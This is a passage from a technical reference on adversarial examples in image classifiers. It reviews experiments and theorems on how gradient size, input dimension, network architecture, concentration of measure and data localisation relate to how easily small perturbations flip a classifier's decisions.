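They first checked whether gradients predict vulnerability. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at many strengths, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average gradient size predicted almost exactly how often an attack changed the network's answer, regardless of the defence. The linear approximation was still rough. In networks for enlarged images, the gradient at the original image was only about half as large as the gradients around it, though the two rose and fell together throughout training. This gap fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that gradients change a good deal on the way to an adversarial example.

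The main test used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which raises d up to 64-fold and √d up to eightfold. The weights in each convolution were spaced out so that it covered a similar share of the image at every size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed the same. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales signals during training and is not covered by the theorem.

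The attack in this test was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image file and about a fortieth of the common limit of 8/255. A linear approximation should work best for such small changes, so the test is good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about the larger attacks that most experimenters use.

Adversarial training reduced the growth with d and, when strong enough, removed it. The theory explains why. Averaging the loss over an original input and its attacked version gives, for small ε,

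L + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖\*

so adversarial training acts as a penalty on large gradients. Mild adversarial training cost almost no accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence on d disappeared. For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were equally vulnerable at all four image sizes, as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32×32.

Shrinking images that were enlarged by copying pixels loses no information. To test images with real detail, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues grouped about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels into 12 classes and made smaller versions. Vulnerability again grew with the input dimension d. But adversarial training on the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on the smaller ones. Shrinking images is therefore a poor defence when the lost detail contains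 information that a network can learn to use robustly.

On the enlarged CIFAR-10 training images, gradients shrank steadily after about 50 passes through the data and stopped depending on d, even without adversarial training. On test images, however, they kept growing and remained proportional to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that gradients return to their initial properties away from the training points. If so, the √d scaling comes from initialisation and persists on test images because training's effect on the gradients doesn't generalise.

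Longer training made this worse. On the 256-pixel images, the test error fell throughout training, but the test loss began to rise after 40 to 50 passes, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping when the test loss was lowest made the network slightly less accurate but much less vulnerable.

### Random networks and single gradient steps

The size of a gradient is an indirect measure of vulnerability. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the gradients of the scores ten times as large but changes none of the network's decisions. Several theorems avoid this problem because they concern how far an input must move to flip the sign of a random network's output.

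Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) explain why the distance to an adversarial example is short in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. If an input with d features has length √d, a typical feature is about 1 in size. With standard random weights, the output is then about 1 in size and the gradient about 1 in length. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so a step of roughly unit length along it is enough to flip the output's sign. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length.

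If the output is 1.5 and the gradient has length 1, the necessary step has length 1.5. That is 5.4% of the input's length for an MNIST digit and 0.4% for a 224×224 photograph. The step has the same length in both cases, but in the photograph it is spread over more features. Fooling a random linear classifier also requires a change of about 1/√d of the input's length, and no attack could succeed with a much smaller one.

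*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The attack follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step, and the perturbation distance includes an extra logarithmic factor. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including cases where some other classifier would be perfectly robust, so the weakness comes from the network and not the data.

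Later theorems removed most of the restrictions on the network's shape. Bubeck and colleagues allowed two-layer networks with many more neurons than inputs. They also noted that, for ReLU networks, one perturbation direction works for every input, so an attacker would not need to compute a new gradient each time. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, but its proof requires even the narrowest layer to be at least as wide as a logarithm raised to a power of 240 or more. No real network is that wide, so the theorem describes a trend and gives no guarantee at practical sizes.

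Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows as a large enough power of the input dimension d. Such a network has no adversarial examples only because it gives nearly every input the same answer.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) drops the limit on width and allows almost any activation function. Its proof also requires less linearity than earlier ones, since the network has to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack, not throughout the surrounding region. Under this weaker condition, the linear argument is consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements.

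#### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers use convolutions, whose repeated weights are not independent of one another. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the theory to them with a geometric argument about rotating the input. The argument proves that an adversarial example exists but does not give a way to find it. In the worst case, the distance within which one is guaranteed to exist shrinks as the number of channels (values at each position in the input, three for a colour photograph of any size) grows, not as the total number of features grows.

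In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) recovered the shorter distance, which is the input's length divided by √d, where d counts every feature. They also showed that one gradient step finds an adversarial perturbation of this size with probability at least 95%. Their proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would work there. It also requires the number of channels to grow at least with the logarithm of the number of positions. Enlarging a photograph adds positions but no channels, so the theorem does not cover experiments that raise an image's resolution.

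#### From random to trained networks

A random network has not learned anything, so these theorems use the changed-prediction definition of an adversarial example. They show that networks are fragile before training. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay linear enough to be fragile for the same reason.

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied "lazy" training, in which a very wide network learns while its weights stay close to their starting values. Such networks can provably classify new inputs well, yet an attack that takes a single gradient step still fools them. The weights of networks in practical use often move much further from their starting values, so the result does not cover all of those networks.

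Montanari and Wu also describe a theorem by Vardi and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks trained to fit their data perfectly. These networks are not robust if they are trained on at most about √d examples. For 224×224 photographs, that is fewer than 400 images, far below the size of ordinary image datasets.

Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. After scaling each digit to length 28, they attacked 1,000 of them and found most adversarial examples within a few units of the original digit. These distances agree with the theorems in order of magnitude, but all the digits had 784 pixels, so the experiment does not test how the distance changes with d.

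On test images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect of the initial weights did not fade as training continued. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper bound on a trained network's adversarial risk in which this effect does fade, but the argument relies on a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

### Pooling, residual connections and attention

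Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling is an exception to their claim that architecture does not matter. Average pooling shrinks an image inside the network by replacing each block of values with its mean. In a block of *a* values, each gets a fixed weight of 1/*a*, whereas a random weight would typically be about 1/√*a*. Each such layer therefore divides the gradient by √*a*, so averaging over 2×2 blocks halves it. If a network did all its shrinking this way, down to one value per channel, its gradient entries would fall to about 1/*d* and the dependence on input size would disappear, at least before training.

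They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks of each type. Networks with average pooling were more robust than those that shrank the image by skipping positions or by keeping each block's maximum, and about as accurate. The gain in robustness was smaller than predicted because training increased the average-pooling networks' gradients about tenfold. A good architecture can therefore remove the problem at initialisation, but training can still bring some of it back.

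Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also fall outside the theorem because they carry a fixed weight of 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the principles to extend to them but did not prove it. Most of the theory on residual networks concerns depth and bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. According to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), the upper bound for a residual network is a product over its blocks and so grows with depth, though scaling the weights suitably can limit this growth.

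Batch normalisation can have a similar effect. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalised network can grow exponentially with depth, even if none of its weight matrices can magnify a signal. This is a worst case, and it adds a source of vulnerability unrelated to the number of input features.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, use residual connections and attention. An attention layer gives each token, such as a word or image patch, a weighted average of information from all the tokens. It computes the weights by multiplying the tokens' features together. The slope of a product grows with the size of the numbers multiplied, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for the layer on all inputs, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains.

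For inputs of limited size, a bound does exist. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports a result by Castin and colleagues in which it grows like √n, where n is the number of tokens. Doubling an image's height and width at a fixed patch size quadruples the number of tokens and so doubles the bound. This bound limits the combined change in the outputs for all n tokens, whereas the √d law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimates the typical gradient of a single score. Sensitivity can stay constant while its upper bound rises, so the result does not show whether larger inputs make a transformer's decisions easier to flip.

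## The geometric argument that most points lie near an error

Some theorists argue that in a high-dimensional space almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. If a model's errors fill such a region, almost every input is a small step from an error, whatever the model's architecture and training. On this view, better network design would not remove the vulnerability, whereas it should if the cause were how networks scale their gradients.

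### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

On a globe of radius 1, a band that reaches a height of 0.1 on each side of the equator covers 10% of the surface. On a sphere in more dimensions, the same band covers far more. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Height is one of these coordinates, and for large d it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The band covers about 68% of the sphere when d = 100 and 99.8% when d = 1,000. The choice of north pole is arbitrary, so the same is true of any equator.

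When d = 1,000, nearly all points in the southern hemisphere lie just south of the equator, within 0.1 of the northern hemisphere. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, any set that covers half the sphere has at least as many points within a given distance of it as a hemisphere has. Breaking the set into scattered patches brings more points close to it.

This is concentration of measure. The concentration function describes it for any space:

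α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2

Here μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in A, and A_ε contains every point within distance ε of A. So α(ε) is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than ε from a set covering half the space. For the sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the bound

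α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

with distances measured along the surface. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 38% for d = 100, 0.4% for d = 1,000 and about 10⁻²² for d = 10,000.

### From a small error set to almost every input

A model with a 1% error rate has an error set much smaller than half the space, so the definition does not apply to it directly. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) handles this case in two steps.

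If α(b) is below 1% for some distance b, then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. If instead at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error, then by concentration more than 99% of the space would lie within b of those inputs. The errors make up 1% of the space, so at least one error would lie within b of one of those inputs, which contradicts the assumption.

The inputs within b of an error therefore cover more than half the space, so the definition applies to them. All but α(b) of the space lies within b of this set. So at least 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error. On the unit sphere, 2b is about 0.26 for d = 500 and 0.018 for d = 100,000.

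The proof never mentions how the model works. It needs only these premises:

- The model's errors have a non-negligible probability. (In theorems about perfect classifiers, the space outside a class region takes the place of the error set.)
- The data is spread over the space, so that concentration holds for the inputs that actually occur.
- The distance is in a norm for which the space is concentrated. A space can be concentrated in one norm and not in another.

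The first premise makes this an error-region theorem, so a classifier with no errors is exempt.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument on artificial data that satisfies the premises exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to identify which one. With d = 500, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points.

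They then searched for errors, which were too rare to find by sampling, using a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step. The attacked input therefore keeps its true label and remains a possible data point. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

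With the same training in lower dimensions, however, the attack found no errors for d between 10 and 90, though some may have existed. At d = 100, it found some at a mean distance of about 0.7.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The best a model can do is to pack all its errors into one cap around a pole. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, so the cap stretches from the pole down to a height of 2.33/√d. In high dimensions that is almost at the equator, where most of the points are.

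| Error rate | d = 500 | d = 3,072 | d = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Greater accuracy buys little distance. A model that makes 100,000 times fewer errors can be only 2.2 times as far from them.

These distances are for a sphere of radius 1, on which features shrink as d grows. If a typical feature keeps a size of 1, the sphere has a radius of √d and the bound becomes Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% at any d. The ℓ2 length of the attack in the weak-features model also stayed at 2.33. Both arguments imply that larger inputs are more vulnerable only when the attack is measured by its typical change per feature, not by its total length.

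Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five sizes of training set, to see how close real networks come to the bound. They measured each network several times during training, and the distances to errors were always close to the largest possible for the error rate. A network with eight layers and 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one. On this data, then, the networks were vulnerable because they made errors at all, and they could become much more robust only by becoming much more accurate.

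#### A network with no errors

The simpler network squares the values of its hidden neurons and adds them up. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the α's are coefficients that depend on the network's weights. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on unlimited data at d = 500, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make vulnerability inevitable. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the result for concentric spheres as covering even an optimal classifier, but this network is a counterexample.)

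When the same network was trained on only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. It was accurate because a random input has about the same squared length along every axis, so coefficients that are too large cancel those that are too small. An attacker can undo the cancellation by turning the input towards the axes with the wrong coefficients. As d increases, there are more ways for the coefficients to be wrong while their average is right.

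Training can also introduce errors into a perfect solution. In another run, the researchers started the network with every coefficient correct. As training continued, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, even if errors appear elsewhere.

### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

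Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for errors. Their inputs have d features between 0 and 1, as an image does, so they fill a cube instead of lying on a sphere. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then for a random input from the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a change of ℓ2 length ε or less makes it do so, is at least

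1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent; this is the corrected form from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

The proof starts from the part of the cube outside the class region, which makes up at least half of the volume. By concentration, almost every point of the cube lies within ε of this part. The remaining points are safe, and their volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If the class has density at most U, a point drawn from it is safe with probability at most U times this bound.

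An image of 64×64 pixels in three colours has d = 12,288. An MSE of 0.0001, which is a typical change of 2.5/255 per value, corresponds to an ℓ2 length of √(12,288 × 0.0001), or about 1.11. With U = 1, the theorem then guarantees that at least 99.7% of inputs are misclassified or open to attack. Keeping the MSE constant shows the effect of d:

| Input | d | ℓ2 length at an MSE of 0.0001 | Guaranteed share if U = 1 |
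|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.28 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.55 | 89% |
| 64×64 colour image | 12,288 | 1.11 | 99.7% |
| 224×224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 3.88 | almost 100% |

In the extreme case of U = 1, every class is spread evenly over the whole cube, so no classifier could tell the classes apart. If ten classes each fill a separate tenth of the cube, U is 10 and the guarantee for the 64×64 image falls to 97%.

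The guarantee weakens quickly as the data becomes less spread out. A class that uses only half the brightness range in k features, and the full range in all others, has U = 2^k. For the 64×64 image, nine such features out of 12,288 are enough to make the formula negative, so it guarantees nothing at this MSE. For the 224×224 photograph, 73 are enough. Whether the guarantee holds for real photographs therefore depends on how spread out they are, which has to be measured.

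#### When the true label changes too

The theorem covers perfect classifiers because it uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's output on the changed input with the original input's label. Suppose the true class depends only on whether the first feature is above 0.5. A perfect classifier has its boundary there, and every input can cross it with a change of at most 0.5 to that feature. With 12,288 features, this change has an MSE of at most about 0.00002. The attack succeeds on every input under this definition, even though the true class also changes and the classifier labels the changed input correctly.

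People would normally see that such a small change to a photograph doesn't alter its true label. But the theorem applies to any rule that assigns labels, including human judgement, so if it held for photographs, people could be fooled by equally small changes. Either people can be fooled this way, or photographs don't meet the theorem's conditions.

Letting the classifier answer "don't know" only partly solves the problem. The regions with class labels could then be very small, and an attacker might find it hard to move an input from one to another. But Shafahi and colleagues point out that the attacker could still push inputs into the "don't know" region and make the classifier useless.

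#### Why the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

The cube theorem's formula is the same for an ℓ∞ budget, but ε is now the largest change to any one feature. This means ε no longer grows with d, and only values well below 1 are of interest. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even for U = 1.

The classifier that uses only the first feature shows why no better theorem is possible without further assumptions. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 succeeds only when the first feature is within 0.031 of the boundary. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, that is about 6% of them, regardless of the number of features. An ℓ2 attack with the same typical change per feature can have a norm of up to 0.031 × √d, or about 3.5 for a 64×64 image, and the attacker can apply as much of that as necessary to the first feature. The cube theorem's strong results for small MSEs therefore include attacks that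 change a few features a great deal.

More classes help an ℓ∞ attacker because smaller regions have a larger share of their volume near a boundary. If 1,000 classes each fill a thousandth of the cube, a tighter version of the bound guarantees that the attack succeeds on about 24% of inputs with perturbations of up to 8/255. This figure doesn't depend on d either.

Shafahi and colleagues note that the guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks is much stronger on the sphere. This is partly an effect of scale, because a typical feature on the unit sphere is only 1/√d in size. To cross an equator that depends on one feature, an attacker still has to change that feature by about its typical size.

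### Other kinds of data

The cube and the sphere are not special cases. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many other spaces in which α(ε) falls just as fast, and their proof applies to all of them. It also works when the features are categories or yes/no answers, provided they are independent of one another. The distance is then the ℓ0 size. For a model with an error rate of 1%, their bound implies that an attacker can reach an error from 99% of inputs by changing at most about 3.03√d features:

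| Number of features | Changes that are enough for 99% of inputs | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 304 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |

For a table with 30 columns, the guarantee is almost useless, because changing 17 of them would usually produce a different applicant. The guarantee also assumes that features are independent, and columns such as income and debt are not. It is much stronger for inputs with thousands of independent features. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attack can also be found quickly when features are independent.

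Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, allows each class its own distribution. The distribution has to satisfy a transport-cost inequality, which limits how far probability must move to turn it into another distribution that differs from it only slightly. Normal distributions satisfy it, as do even spreads over spheres. If σ is the noise level within a class, the critical attack length is

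σ · √(2 ln(1/error rate))

which is 3.03σ for an error rate of 1%. At twice that length, robust accuracy for the class is at most 1%. The critical length does not shrink as d grows, but the typical change per feature does, in proportion to 1/√d.

Dohmatob also gives this smaller figure as a limit on the largest change to any feature, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the features of a class are independent standard normal variables and the model errs only when the first feature exceeds 2.33, which gives an error rate of 1%. An attacker then has to raise the first feature by at least 2.33 to cause an error on half of all inputs, whatever the number of features d. The limit does hold when the evidence is spread over many weak features, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

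#### Images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider images that come from a generator, a function that turns k random settings into a picture. The settings are independent standard normal variables, so concentration holds for them even if it fails for the pixels. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the settings changes the picture only slightly. Let L be the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within an ℓ2 distance η is at least

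1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

With η = 2L, that is 83% of images. If the images are scaled to have the same typical length as the settings, about √k, the attack is about 2L/√k of the image's length. For L = 1, this is a fifth of the length with k = 100 settings and a fiftieth with k = 10,000.

The number of pixels does not appear in the bound, so by this argument, raising the resolution of the same pictures does not increase vulnerability unless the extra detail requires more settings. The relevant dimension is closer to the data's intrinsic dimension than to its input dimension.

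Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real classifiers, using a generator with 100 settings for each dataset. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that changes of at most 10% of the image's length could fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. In practice, changes of about 0.02% fooled two ordinary networks on a quarter of the images, and changes of 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network was therefore 50 times more vulnerable than the bound requires. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the measured figures were between 0.4% and 1.4%. The researchers suspect that the bound is loose because they had to estimate the generator's smoothness cautiously, but a bound this far above the measured values explains little of these networks' vulnerability.

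Attacks had to change the image more when the result had to be a picture that the generator could produce. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the change was about 0.5% of the image's length, more than 20 times the figure without that restriction. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this gap can be reduced by replacing each input with the nearest picture from the generator before classifying it, which makes the unrestricted distance at least half the restricted one.

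The theorem also implies that if small changes can't fool people, then a smooth generator with a very large number of settings cannot be an accurate model of natural images. A generator with 100 settings could still be accurate, because the bound is then large enough to allow for robust human vision.

### Errors in random noise

All these theorems assume something about where the data lies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues avoid this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) by adding normally distributed noise to a single image, which spreads the noisy copies out in every direction, whatever the original images are like.

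For a linear model, the error rate on noisy copies determines the distance from the original image to the nearest error:

distance = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. If σ = 0.1 and the model misclassifies 1% of the copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is σ√d away from the original. In three dimensions that is 0.17, so the nearest error is farther off than the typical copy. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54, and the nearest error is 24 times closer.

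The geometry is the same as on the sphere. In high dimensions, the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√d around the original, and a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of them has to pass near the centre. The distance of 0.23 does not depend on d, but it looks smaller in high dimensions because the noise that produces the same error rate is much longer.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula works for them. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most measurements were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

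For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula roughly predicted the distance to one particular wrong label, but not to the nearest error overall. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

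For the noisy copies, a theorem limits the distance to an error without assuming that the error boundary is flat. For any model, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate), with the error rate measured on those copies. The five networks tested were all close to this limit, so the geometric argument is nearly exact for real networks on noisy images, and making them more robust to errors near those images requires lowering their error rate in noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that errors lie near the original images, because a model could satisfy it and still have an error-free region around each one. The evidence for the original images is the observed fit to the linear formula.

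In this argument, d matters only if the error rate in noise stays about the same as d grows. A network that averaged out the noise better on larger images would make fewer errors at the same σ, and its errors would be farther away.

### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "approved". The target region can be much smaller than half of the space, so concentration does not apply to it directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case in 2026, using the same kind of two-step argument that works for a small error set.

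They assume that the classifier gives every class at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube's volume, regardless of d. The first step enlarges the target region until it covers at least half of the cube, which takes an ℓ2 distance of at most

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

The second step, of length ε, then reaches almost all of the cube, as in an untargeted attack. Choosing the target increases the distance by the length of the first step, which is 0.86 for ten classes of equal volume and 1.48 for 1,000.

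This extra length doesn't depend on d. At a fixed MSE, however, the length of the untargeted attack grows as √d, so the extra cost becomes less and less important. Starting from an untargeted attack with an MSE of 0.0001, the proof gives these increases:

| d | MSE of the targeted attack, ten equal classes | MSE of the targeted attack, 1,000 equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 3.1 times as high | 5.5 times as high |
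| 150,528 | 1.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| 10,000,000 | 1.05 times as high | 1.10 times as high |

The theorem needs bounded class densities, so it relies on the same doubtful premise as the cube theorem, that the data is spread out. The assumption about volume may also fail, even for an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it reasonable in that case because the average share of the cube per class is fixed, but accuracy constrains a classifier only where data occurs. If the images occupy a tiny part of the cube, a classifier could be accurate on all of them while giving one class a share of the total volume that shrinks towards zero as d grows.

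## Whether real data meets the geometric argument's conditions

The theorem for perfect classifiers assumes that the data is spread over the input space, which is doubtful for photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) identified the conditions data must meet for a robust classifier to exist.

### Localised classes

A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. Formally, there is a region S with

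q(S) ≥ 1 − b and Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−a·d)

where q(S) is the probability that an input from the class falls in S, b is small, a is the decay rate and C is a constant. Suppose every feature of a class ranges evenly from 0 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 1. The class then fills a volume of 0.9^d, so its decay rate is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. With the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, that volume is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹.

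In their first theorem, Pal and colleagues prove that localisation is necessary for robustness: if some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − b against ℓ2 changes of length ε, then at least one class is localised with a decay rate of ε. Inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack lie at least ε inside their class region. Most of a high-dimensional region's volume is close to its surface, so removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)^d of the volume. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, nearly the whole class has to fit inside at most about 0.004% of the region's volume.

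The proof assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the data is at least ε from the ball's surface. That assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is smaller by the same factor of (1 − ε)^d. The exponential shrinkage therefore comes from the assumption, and the robust classifier affects only the constant C.

The cube theorem, applied in reverse, avoids this problem. If a class region takes up at most half of the cube, the inputs in it that withstand an attack occupy a volume of at most about exp(−π·d·MSE). Robustness then requires a decay rate of at least π × MSE, which is about 0.0003 for an MSE of 0.0001. A class would meet this condition if each feature used only 99.97% of the brightness range.

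A condition this easy to meet cannot guarantee robustness. Suppose two classes together fill the cube in which every feature lies between 0 and 0.4, and an input belongs to the second class if its first feature is above 0.2. Both classes are highly localised, but changing one feature by at most 0.2 moves any input from one class to the other.

### Separated classes

For a robust classifier to be certain to exist, the classes must also be far enough apart. Pal and colleagues call for a region S_k for each class k such that

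q_k(S_k) ≥ 1 − b and q_k(all points within 2ε of another class's region) ≤ c

Their second theorem proves that some classifier then has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − b − c against changes of length ε. This classifier outputs k at every point within ε of S_k, except where these enlarged regions overlap. The definition also requires the regions to be small, but the proof relies on their separation and never uses their volume.

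For example, every feature might range from 0 to 0.4 in one class and from 0.6 to 1 in the other. Inputs from different classes are then at least 0.2√d apart, and b and c are both zero for any ε below 0.1√d. A classifier that checks whether the average feature is above 0.5 still classifies every input correctly after any change with an MSE below 0.01, however many features there are.

The geometric argument can fail to apply even when one class is spread out. In another of Pal and colleagues' examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on the unit sphere, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. If the classifier's boundary follows the edge of the first class, an attack of length 0.01 succeeds on 10% of that class and almost none of the second, because nearly all of the second class lies around the equator, far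 from the first. The argument doesn't apply because the first class's region has almost no volume.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, proved similar results for attacks that change a few features by any amount. If a classifier withstands changes to k features, at least one class lies mostly in a region with volume at most C·exp(−k²/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, the exponential factor is 0.97 when k = 10, which is almost no restriction, and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ when k = 300. The separation theorem holds for any measure of distance.

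### Two meanings of "concentrated"

The 2023 paper uses "concentrated" for what this reference calls "localised". This is confusing because, in the earlier theorems, concentration of measure makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Pal and colleagues switched to "localised" in 2024, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use that word.

Data can become more localised without becoming harder to attack. Pal and colleagues give the example of data spread evenly over a cube of side s. Shrinking s makes the data more localised, but it has no effect on how many features an attacker must change to reach a set covering half the data. It helps an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget, because all distances shrink with the cube.

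Data can therefore be highly localised and still concentrated. The cube theorem's formula then gives no guarantee, but the geometric argument may still hold within the smaller region the data occupies. Ruling out the argument requires measuring concentration directly.

### Fitting boxes to image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections of images: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (the 30 classes of food from their attack experiments) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten image generators). They fitted a box around all the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and computed

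λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the geometric mean fell from 0.45 to 0.05, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. The other collections showed the same trend.

| Collection | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole collection, 32×32 | Whole collection, 96×96 |
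|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

A class that fits in a volume of e^(−λd) must have a density of at least e^(λd) somewhere. With that value for U, the cube theorem guarantees that the share of inputs misclassified or open to attack is at least

1 − exp(−d(π·MSE − λ)) / (2π√(d·MSE))

and any higher peak in the density would weaken the guarantee further. The formula is negative unless the MSE exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed at 64×64 pixels, where the average λ is 1.82, the MSE would have to be above 0.58. Turning an entire image mid-grey changes it by an MSE of at most 0.25, and the attacks in the same study typically needed between 0.000001 and 0.0001. For small changes, then, the theorem guarantees nothing about these images.

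#### How far to trust λ

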